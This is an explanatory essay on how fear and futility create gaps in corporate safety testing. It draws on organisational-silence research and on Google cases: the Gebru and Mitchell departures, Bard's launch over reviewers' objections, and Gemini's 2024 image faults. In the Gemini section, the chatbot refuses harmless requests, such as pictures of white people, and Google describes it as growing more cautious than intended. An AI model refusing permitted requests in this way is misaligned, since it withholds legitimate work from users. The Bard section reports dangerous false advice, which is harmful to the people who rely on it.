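# Fear of career consequences and gaps in safety testing at large technology companies

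## How fear can leave a product untested

Companies test products before release to find faults before customers do. Much of a tester's work consists of listing the ways a product can go wrong, called failure modes, and trying them out. Some products still reach the public with a fault that an hour of testing would have exposed. In February 2024, for example, Google had to stop its Gemini assistant from generating images of people after users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian ones. One possible explanation for such releases is that employees expected the fault, or could easily have looked for it, but avoided testing for it because they feared for their jobs, promotions or standing with colleagues.

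A stair gate for toddlers is a simple example. The manufacturer's routine test is to close the gate, push it with a set force and see whether the latch holds. Adversarial testing, which software companies often call red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a product fail before someone else does. An engineer might ask a three-year-old to get past the gate, or try to open the latch with a spoon. Children climb, so a child going over the top is a foreseeable failure mode. If nobody at the company tests for it, the company has a testing gap. If an engineer does test for it and the child gets over, but the people who approve the gate for sale never hear about it, the family that buys the gate is no better off, so that is a testing gap too.

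Some failure modes are sensitive, meaning that their subject makes them risky for an employee to raise. These subjects include race, sex, children, politics, legal liability and, at AI companies, loss of control over the system itself. For example, an engineer might find that a phone's face-recognition lock is slow in the cold or that it works badly on dark skin. Both are bugs, but colleagues may take a report of the second as an accusation, and the company's lawyers may worry that it will lead to a lawsuit.

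### Five steps from a suspicion to a decision

A suspicion that a product is unsafe affects its release only if someone chooses a test, runs it, writes down the result and reports it to senior managers, and those managers consider it when they decide on the release. Fear can interrupt any of these five steps.

Employees' fears are fairly specific. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson, then at Cornell and Harvard, described the unspoken beliefs that guide people when they consider saying something to a superior. They ran four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, then using a survey to check whether the same beliefs were held more widely, and then building questionnaire scales for five of them. The scales helped predict who stays silent at work, beyond what other known causes could explain. Edmondson later wrote in HR Magazine's *The importance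 of psychological safety* that the interviews covered more than 230 people at all levels of a multinational high-tech company, and that these employees held back good ideas as well as bad news.

Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as "voice"* lists the five beliefs: people who helped create a process will take offence if others want to change it; employees should not mention a problem without solid data or a solution; they should not raise problems with the boss in front of the boss's superiors; they should not embarrass the boss in front of the group without advance notice; and speaking up is bad for one's career. The evidence that these beliefs affect speaking up is good but not uniform. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, found only partial support for them as predictors among 1,032 employees of an investment firm. None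 of this research was about product testing, but each belief could discourage a tester from reporting a problem, as the following example of an invented tester working on the face-recognition lock illustrates.

*Choosing what to test.* To put "failure rate by skin tone" on the test plan, the tester has to say that the lock's failure rate might differ by skin tone. If she believes she needs solid data before mentioning a problem, she will wait, even though only the test could supply that data. Withholding a question, a test or a finding because of the expected personal consequences is self-censorship. At this first step it leaves almost no trace, because no document records a test that nobody proposed.

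A nervous tester can run an easy version of the test that the lock will pass, such as trying it on twelve colleagues in a bright office. In one respect this is worse than no test, because the plan now marks the test as done and nobody will come back to it.

A tester who fears for her career may soften a result when she writes it down, so that "fails for one dark-skinned user in nine" becomes "some variation across lighting conditions". Or she may mention the problem to her manager in conversation and write nothing.

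Hierarchy in itself makes it hard to pass bad test results upward. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviewed older experiments and surveys in which subordinates played down bad news when they reported to superiors. They seemed to do this most when they hoped for promotion or distrusted the supervisor, though the findings were inconsistent. In a large company, results must also pass through several levels of management. If three managers in a row each pass on an awkward result seven times in ten, only about a third of such results reach the top.

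At the final meeting before release, the product manager may know about the result and still say nothing, because her boss and her boss's boss are in the room. The executives can be afraid as well, and an executive who fears bad news does not ask whether anyone tested the lock on dark skin. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, trace much of the silence in companies to top managers who feel threatened by negative feedback, particularly from below, and who therefore avoid it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever brought it.

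### Fear, futility and the tester's sums

People also stay silent because they expect speaking up to be futile, which calls for a different remedy than fear does. Milliken and her co-authors tried to find out how often each reason occurs by interviewing 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, media, pharmaceuticals and other industries, whom they found through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of the 40 could recall a time when they had felt unable to raise something important with a superior. Their concerns included a colleague's incompetence (37.5% of respondents), faulty processes (35%), and ethics and fairness (20%). One man at a non-profit organisation came close to describing a testing gap when he said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

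Of the 40 MBA students, 30% said they had not spoken up because they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damage to relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up was futile, and 22.5% feared retaliation, meaning a lost job or promotion. Most gave more than one reason. Retaliation was the least common of these, and a company rule against it does nothing about colleagues who stop inviting the complainer to meetings. The sample is too small for precise percentages, and surveys of technology workers have since put such questions to larger groups, but the distinction between these reasons holds up well.

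Suppose, as an invented example, that the tester has found the fault in the lock and must decide whether to report it. She speaks up if

Suppose an employee notices that a product is missing a safety test and is deciding whether to report it. She may consider how likely her report is to change the release, what that change is worth to her, how likely she is to suffer a career penalty, and how large the penalty would be. If she weighs only these factors, she will report the gap when the chance of changing the release, multiplied by the value of that change to her, is greater than the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Fear of a likely or severe penalty can therefore keep her silent, and the product may be released without the test even if she thinks the test matters.

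Suppose an employee is deciding whether to raise a concern about a product. She puts the chance that speaking up will change the release at 0.1 and values the change at 10 points. She puts the chance of a penalty, perhaps a stalled career, at only 0.05, but counts it as a loss of 50 points. The expected benefit of speaking up is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so she stays silent, even though she is not especially timid and thinks a penalty is very unlikely.

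If the fault is going to lose the company 10,000 points through recalls, lawsuits and lost customers, a one-in-ten chance of preventing that loss is worth 1,000 points to the company. That is four hundred times the tester's expected loss of 2.5 points, but the benefit would go to the company rather than the tester.

Fear raises the right side of the inequality, while a sense of futility lowers the left side. If nothing else changes, the tester speaks up once she believes the chance of a penalty is below 0.02 or the chance of changing the release is above 0.25. If she thinks she has no chance of changing the release, the left side is zero, and she stays silent even if the company abolishes every penalty.

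Few people make this calculation explicitly. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to weighing expected gains and losses, but note that this comparison leaves out emotion. A frightened person remembers frightening incidents and overestimates the danger. In the example, if the true risk of a penalty were 0.01, the right side would be 0.5, and by her own standards the tester should speak up. But she believes the risk is 0.05, which is enough to stop her. Someone who assumes that employees must never contradict the boss in a meeting may not weigh the gains and losses at all.

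### Why more testers help so little

A company might try to make up for testers' fear of reporting a fault by using more testers. If each of ten testers has a 10% chance of reporting the fault, and each decides independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On the same assumptions, it falls to about 12% with twenty testers and 0.5% with fifty.

The assumption of independence fails. Suppose the average probability that a tester speaks is still 0.1, but it depends on the climate in the company, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each tester speaks with probability 0.19 in a good climate and 0.01 in a bad one. The chance that all ten stay silent is now 51%. With twenty testers it is still 42%, and with fifty it is 30%, because nearly all the extra testers also stay silent in a bad climate. The exact figures depend on these invented probabilities, but any fear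 that the testers share makes total silence more likely than the average would suggest, because the chance of total silence, (1 − *p*)¹⁰, rises more when *p* falls than it drops when *p* rises by the same amount.

There is good reason to think that people at the same company share their fears. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) called employees' widespread withholding of information about problems "organisational silence", and argued that it is a collective phenomenon that individual timidity cannot explain. Their model is theoretical, and the paper contains no new data. In the shorter version of the argument, Morrison and Milliken describe how the belief that dissent is punished spreads. Someone disagrees with management and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, rightly or wrongly, and repeat the story. People who never saw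 any punishment then accept as fact that the company punishes dissent.

The 2003 interviews fit this account. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something, 26 said that colleagues knew about it and were also uneasy about raising it. Better evidence comes from *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, in which Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations about the kind of unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson had identified. They found that members of a team or an organisation can share these beliefs, and that the shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how open managers seemed. The survey did not follow people over time, so it cannot show how the beliefs formed.

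A single senior person can also frighten many teams at once. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarises a 2010 study by Detert and Linda Treviño, who conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large American high-tech firm. When explaining why they felt safe or unsafe speaking up, employees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. Testers with different managers may therefore all have the same vice-president in mind when they decide whether to raise a concern.

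### Why a low count of problems can be a bad sign

Morrison and Milliken warn that top managers may take the absence of complaints as a sign of agreement and success, and may not know that they are missing anything. Edmondson encountered a version of this mistake in a study of hospital drug errors, published in 1996. She had expected to find fewer errors on well-led nursing units, but she found more.

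Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes Edmondson's study of eight units, randomly selected from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors through daily chart reviews, visits to the units and confidential reports from staff. Their counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a questionnaire about their unit. Investigators tended to count more errors in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74 (a value of 1 would mean that the two rankings of the eight units were identical). Ratings of relationships within the unit had the same correlation with error counts.

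Edmondson argued that a count of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to let others know. The data support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because staff reported them, but 0.31 for errors that the investigators also found in patients' charts, where willingness matters less. With eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is indistinguishable from chance. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, spent time on each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the order of the error counts, with one unit out of place. On the most authoritarian unit, one nurse recalled that after she harmed a patient, her manager treated her as if she were "on trial".

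The study covered only eight units, and one of its most direct questions, whether the unit holds mistakes against people, gave a correlation of only 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also conceded that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study therefore does not establish that the open units were safer, but it does give strong reason to distrust the raw count of reported errors. For example, a hypothetical ward that makes ten errors and reports eight looks twice as bad as one that makes twenty and reports four.

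A software team with no open reports about race or children in the week before a launch may likewise have a good product, or it may have testers who have learnt what not to write down. To find out which, somebody has to check a source that does not depend on employees' willingness to speak, as the hospital investigators did with the charts. Such a source could be usage logs, an outside evaluator (an independent body that tests the company's products) or, as a last resort, complaints after release.

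The open units seemed to have what Edmondson calls psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team expect no embarrassment, rejection or punishment for speaking up. A close-knit team can lack psychological safety, because its members may be reluctant to disagree with one another. To test whether it matters, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American office furniture maker and asked managers outside each team to rate the team. She wanted to know how much the teams engaged in what she called learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and experimenting, much as good testers do.

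Teams that felt safer did more of it. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's behaviour and 0.60 when outside managers rated it. The lower figure is more trustworthy, because people who like their team may give it high marks on every question. Edmondson also measured whether members thought their team could achieve its goals. She reasoned that people admit errors only if they expect that the team won't reject them and will use the information. This second belief is related to futility, though it concerns the team's ability rather than management's willingness to listen. Once she accounted for psychological safety, the belief no longer helped predict members' own ratings, but it still helped predict the outside managers' ratings. Fear appears to have been the larger obstacle at this company, but not the only one.

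The study looked at one furniture maker at one point in time, so it does not establish whether feeling safe leads people to discuss errors or whether fruitful discussions make them feel safe. Members of the same team gave similar answers about how safe they felt, but answers differed a good deal between teams in the same company. Testers may therefore be frightened at a firm known for openness, or at ease at one with a bad reputation, so general remarks about a company's culture are weak evidence about what happened to one test.

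### Telling fear from its rivals

Testing gaps can also arise without fear. If a company moves a launch date forward, testers may drop whatever they have not finished. A test may be missing because nobody thought of it, which happens often with new products. Lawyers may tell staff not to run a test, or not to put its result in writing, because a court might later order the company to hand over the document. Sometimes managers release a product despite a test's warning. Strictly, this is not a testing gap, since the result reached the people who decided, but it looks the same from outside.

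Each explanation predicts a different record.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Messages from the time show employees deciding not to raise the matter; someone who raised a similar one paid for it; the team tested ordinary failure modes and skipped sensitive ones of equal difficulty | Several people raised the matter in writing and suffered nothing |
| Haste | The team cut tests of every kind; staff asked for more time | The team found time for longer and less important tests |
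| Missing test | Nobody inside the company had described the failure mode; staff added the test without fuss once they knew | Staff discussed the failure in private, or an earlier product had failed in the same way |
| Legal caution | Lawyers gave instructions about what to test, record or share | Staff were free to test and record, and did not |
| Overruled warning | A clear warning reached the people who decided, before they decided | Those people first learnt of the failure from the public |

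To tell whether fear explains gaps in testing, the most useful single check is probably to compare how well a team tested for sensitive and ordinary failures. A team in a hurry has no particular reason to treat tests involving race differently from tests of battery life. If the gaps cluster around subjects that are dangerous to mention, haste alone is an unlikely explanation, but legal caution could still be one, since lawyers worry about the same subjects.

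The causes also reinforce one another. A tight deadline makes it riskier for an employee to be the one who delays the launch. An instruction from the legal department may work only because employees are afraid to disobey it. Employees who see a warning overruled come to see warnings as useless, so the next gap may result from a sense of futility rather than fear. In most cases, it makes sense to ask how much fear contributed and whether the company would have released the product in the same state without it.

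When fear stops everyone from proposing a safety test, it leaves no written record. There would also be no record if nobody had thought of the test, so a missing record doesn't prove that employees were afraid. Showing that fear was the cause requires positive evidence, such as a message expressing it, a known penalty for speaking up, or a sudden rise in reports after a feared manager leaves. What an employee wrote before the release is stronger evidence than what the same employee recalls afterwards, when everyone knows how the product failed and some of the witnesses are suing.

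## Google's ethics researchers and the launch of Bard, 2020 to 2023

Google's employees had a far more public example of how fear spreads than the one Morrison and Milliken gave, a missed promotion that colleagues blamed on dissent. Between December 2020 and February 2021, the company parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, a group of about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. In March 2023 it released a chatbot, Bard, although two of its reviewers wanted to hold it back. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal, reports that more than a dozen current and former employees described the departures as a turning point. It is less clear that the departures weakened the review of Bard.

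### Two departures

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethics research team with Margaret Mitchell, was known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. In autumn 2020, she, Mitchell, several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper about large language models, AI systems that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised its concerns: the energy used in training, racist and sexist material in collections of text too large for anyone to check, research effort drawn away from other approaches, and fluent text that fools readers. The paper contained no new experiments, but the models it discussed included BERT, which Google used in its search engine.

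*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes what followed. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had known about the paper since October and had told Gebru he would learn from reading it. In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive above Gebru's manager, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her about a week. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of objections that he could read to Gebru but not give her. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. The same day she complained to an internal mailing list for women that Google was silencing marginalised people. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the message to the list.

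Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced Gebru's message to the list and an email in which Dean treated her conditions as a resignation. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making the models more efficient and less biased. The dispute is partly about what to call her departure, since both sides agree that Gebru set conditions for staying and that Google decided when she left.

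Dean's objections to the paper are hard to accept as the whole explanation. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. An academic conference later accepted the paper Dean had criticized. Simonite also reports other theories from inside the company, including the money at stake in search and advertising and a turf war with other ethics teams.

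Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's exit, and she used a script to search her own work email for notes about discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021, saying that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts (Kahn, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, 2021). It fired her on 19 February and told reporters that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing (Dastin and Dave, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, 2021).

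Neither woman lost her job for reporting a failed product test. Their colleagues could still conclude that criticism was dangerous, and some evidence from the time suggests that they did. Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to name the paper's Google authors, for fear of repercussions. BloombergQuint reported that Mitchell, while still at the company, wrote in an email that the "chilling effects" of decisions made behind the scenes continued to haunt her. However, about 2,700 employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru. Signing a letter with thousands of others is safer than objecting alone to a product launch, but fewer employees would have signed if the workforce had been thoroughly frightened.

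### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had begun to tighten its control of research on sensitive topics before either woman left. Reuters reported the new procedure in December 2020, in an article that Insurance Journal published as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three employees said the procedure had started in June. Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. It now also asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, such as face analysis, emotion detection, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list covered dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, self-driving cars and systems that recommend content. Reuters could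 not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. For a paper on recommendation systems, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The researchers removed every reference to Google products. In their draft, they had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and discriminatory results, but in the published version they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness. In another paper, the authors softened a passage about mistakes by Google Translate.

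A third paper showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had deleted the finding about copyrighted text. Dastin and Dave saw the email and obtained Google's reply. The company denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone and said they had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms.

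Google declined to comment on the original Reuters story. On an internal web page, the company explained that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. In February 2021 Dean told staff that the review "is and was confusing", and his colleagues promised a questionnaire to guide authors and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Disputes continued, and in January 2022 Google's reviewers asked El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, for substantial changes to a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. He refused, published the paper through his university and resigned the following year.

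The procedure could interrupt two of the five steps between a suspicion and a decision. A scientist who must talk to lawyers before studying bias in YouTube may choose an easier subject, and if lawyers delete a finding, it stays out of the written results. Legal caution explains the deletions better than fear does, because the researchers had found the problem, written it down and argued about it. It is unknown whether the rule also discouraged researchers from starting such studies.

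Google applied the rule to papers for publication, so its researchers could still test a product and tell the team that built it. The Ethical AI team, for example, had noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member raised this privately with an engineer on the project, and the Gmail team eventually stopped using gendered pronouns in the suggestions.

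### Two more years of caution

Google mostly did not become less careful in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that the departures had not badly weakened product review. In September 2021 Reuters interviewed AI ethics chiefs at three companies about projects their review panels had stopped. The story, carried by Claims Journal as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), reported that Google had turned down a lending project because the technology could perpetuate race and gender biases, and had blocked new features for analysing emotions since early 2020. Some of these decisions came before Gebru left, but in 2021 a committee in Google's cloud division also began reviewing a service, on sale since 2015, that sorted photographs of faces by expression, according to NDTV.

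Google also kept its chatbots from the public. A former product manager said in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that in 2020 the company's leaders refused even a limited release of one called Meena, on the grounds that it did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. A year later they were still refusing to release its successor, LaMDA, and two of LaMDA's main developers left in frustration. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient and whom Google fired, the company considered a release in May 2022 and again decided against it.

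This caution is only partial evidence that the reviewers were doing well. Executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, so they might have held the chatbots back whatever the reviewers thought. Still, Zoubin Ghahramani, a research vice president at Google, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that letting people mass-produce text without controls would be irresponsible. He said this about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after Gebru's exit.

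Google changed its policy within weeks in response to ChatGPT. It declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the senior council that reviewed AI projects to fast-track them. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group that checked products against Google's AI principles, afterwards summed up the message to her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line". The New York Times heard a recording of her remarks, and Communications Today reprinted its article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

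In December Gennai also told her group that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for release. She said products would still need 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

### The review of Bard

Google asked employees to try Bard before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

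In March two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She told Business Insider that she had passed the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023). Bard opened to some users on 21 March.

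The ethics staff who spoke to Bloomberg said that managers had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them, and that speaking up had become futile. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in the cloud division and for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. A former employee who had asked to work on fairness said that managers discouraged this so persistently that it affected their performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher who now works at the institute Gebru founded, called the period after the departures "a scary time" for people whose job was to say that a product was not ready.

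Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers, and the Times interviewed 15 across Google and Microsoft. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these interviews cannot show how common their views were. The screenshots and the recording are better evidence because they date from before the launch.

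### Fear or competition

Google's staff completed the first three of the five steps. They chose dangerous subjects to test, ran the tests and wrote down the results. The process failed at the fourth or fifth step, depending on whose account is right. If Gennai softened the evaluation, the executives received a milder warning than the reviewers had written, and Bard had a testing gap. If she passed on a longer list of risks and left out only the verdict, the executives knew the risks and overruled the warning. The second account seems closer to the truth about the risk of factual errors, since the executives hardly needed an evaluation to learn of it after Google's public preview in February had contained an error.

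Fear among the reviewers explains little about Bard. They and many testers objected in writing, and neither Bloomberg nor the Times reported that anyone faced consequences for doing so. Fear could have influenced Gennai, who had just heard the company's top lawyer tell everyone to comply. She may equally have agreed with the priority, or been applying a rule about what reviewers were supposed to decide. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is correct.

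Competition fits the timing of Bard's release much better than fear of career consequences does. Google held its chatbots back for two years after Gebru left, then released one less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft, which had had no public dispute like the one over Gebru, launched its own chatbot in February 2023 despite written warnings from its ethicists and other employees that it could spread disinformation. Its reviewers were not in a strong position either, since the company had dispersed most of one large ethics team the previous October. Bard would probably have come out in much the same state if Gebru and Mitchell had stayed.

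The departures may have weakened review for a reason other than fear. Google lost two senior researchers who were willing to argue with product teams, and then their manager, Samy Bengio, resigned, so reviewers who objected to Bard had fewer allies. In 2023, staff complained mainly that their efforts were futile. Gebru had already made that complaint in her last message to the mailing list, where she told colleagues to stop writing documents because it made no difference.

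Fear may have mattered more for failures that nobody complained about. The published complaints about Bard concern false and dangerous answers, which testers can report without accusing a colleague of prejudice. They do not show that people felt equally free to test for racial bias, the kind of work that the former employee said had damaged a performance review. Google's next conspicuous failure, in 2024, involved how Gemini depicted race in images of people.

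Google has since replaced much of the structure it used to review Bard. According to Wired, it split up Gennai's group early in 2024 and moved much of the group's work to trust and safety staff. In February 2025 it rewrote its AI principles and dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. By then a council inside Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, was reviewing the safety assessments of new Gemini models.

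## Google Gemini's images of people, 2024

In February 2024, Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, a few days after adding an image generator. About three weeks after launching the image generator, the company stopped it from depicting people because it had drawn historical figures as the wrong race and refused some requests for white people. Nobody could report this fault without bringing up race, which makes fear of career consequences a more plausible explanation here than it was with Bard.

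### What users received

One user asked Gemini for a German soldier in 1943 and got a refusal. The Bangkok Post reported that when he tried again and misspelt "soldier", he received several pictures of people of colour in German uniforms. A reporter's attempt, described on downes.ca, produced what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, described pictures of a Black George Washington, and other users posted similarly inaccurate pictures of popes and Vikings.

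The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gemini also declined to draw white people, though it would draw Black, American Indian and Asian people on request. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product management for Gemini, called this "an apparent oversight".

It is hard to say how often either fault occurred, because users posted their most striking results and some were looking for proof of a plot against white people. Block and Reingold (2024) wrote in the Free Press article *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that a search for Nazis gave "almost exclusively" Black ones, which does not match the mixed set the reporter received. But Google did not dispute that the faults were real, and on 22 February it temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

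### How a hidden rewrite changes a picture

AI image generators learn from huge collections of pictures and reproduce their imbalances. Studies have found that, without filters, they tend to show lighter-skinned men when someone asks for a person, WSVN reported. A company can correct this by collecting more varied pictures and retraining the generator, but that is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to change the user's request before the generator receives it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's ChatGPT was already rewriting requests for the image generator DALL-E 3, so that someone who asked for a typical American would usually get white, Asian and Black people.

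Users do not see the change because they type their requests into a chatbot, which writes the instructions for the image generator. In a hypothetical example, a company gives its chatbot the rule "if a request mentions a person and gives no ethnicity, add a variety of ethnicities". The rule works well for "someone walking a dog", but it also applies to "a German soldier in 1943". A reader who knows some history can infer the soldier's likely ethnicity, but the rule depends only on the words in the request, so the chatbot asks for a Black soldier and an Asian soldier and the generator draws them. To prevent this, somebody has to think of the exception, add it to the rule and test that it works.

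Google confirmed part of this explanation on 23 February. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and had tuned it to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

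Raghavan did not mention rewriting, and "tuning" could mean either that or further training of the model. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treated the rewriting as fact, but Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions behind it.

The fullest description comes from Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the online publication Pirate Wires. People close to the project, whom he did not name, described the following sequence:

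1. The user asks for a picture in the chat window, and Gemini recognises the request as one for an image.
2. Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model whose only job is to rewrite it. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes a request for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench, a Native American in a hard hat, and so on.
3. The image model checks the rewritten request against rules on matters such as self-harm, children and real people.
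4. It generates the pictures, checks them against the same kind of rules and returns them to the user.

Google's engineers had trained the small rewriting model on examples from a third language model, which worked from several pages of instructions about diversity. One source told Solana that his team spent "probably half" of its engineering hours on this system, a figure nobody outside Google can check.

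If the description is right, it helps to explain how the images of soldiers passed the checks. Both checks look for forbidden content, and a picture of a Black man in a German uniform breaks no rule about self-harm or children. The system never compares the finished picture with the user's original request. The rewriting model learned from examples, so it would have left historical requests unchanged only if enough of those examples taught it to. This would fit Raghavan's statement that the tuning did not account for such cases.

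The refusals are harder to explain. A misspelled request for a German soldier got through, which suggests that one part of the system checked for particular words while another could interpret the request despite the misspelling. Raghavan's phrase "over time" could also mean that the model became more cautious after Google tested it. In that case, an early test of "a white veterinarian with a dog" could have passed, and the gap in testing would be that nobody repeated it.

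### Six months of repairs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that pictures of people should return within the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). He said Google had meant Gemini to show a universal range of possibilities but had applied the idea "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024).

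The next day Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were completely unacceptable. He promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" ("evals" are standard sets of tests for an AI model), according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*.

The repair took six months. In August Google began to let Gemini generate pictures of people again, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Paying customers who wrote in English got the feature first, and free users got it later. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it had improved its evaluation sets and run red-teaming exercises. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

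Google evidently set up some of the testing quickly. By early March its co-founder Sergey Brin was saying that Gemini was at least 80% better on "the test cases that we've covered" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*). So within about two weeks of the pause, Google had a set of cases and was measuring progress on them. It could presumably have written many of them before the launch.

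### The mistake Google already knew about

Google had good reason to worry about the opposite error. In May 2015 it released Google Photos, an app that labelled the people and things in users' pictures. The next month a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the app had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

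Eight years later, Google's photo app still had no gorilla label. For The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters collected 44 pictures of people, animals and objects and searched them with several companies' apps. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primates it recognised were lemurs. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of the labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Apple's app had nearly the same gaps, so a company could be this careful without having Google's history.

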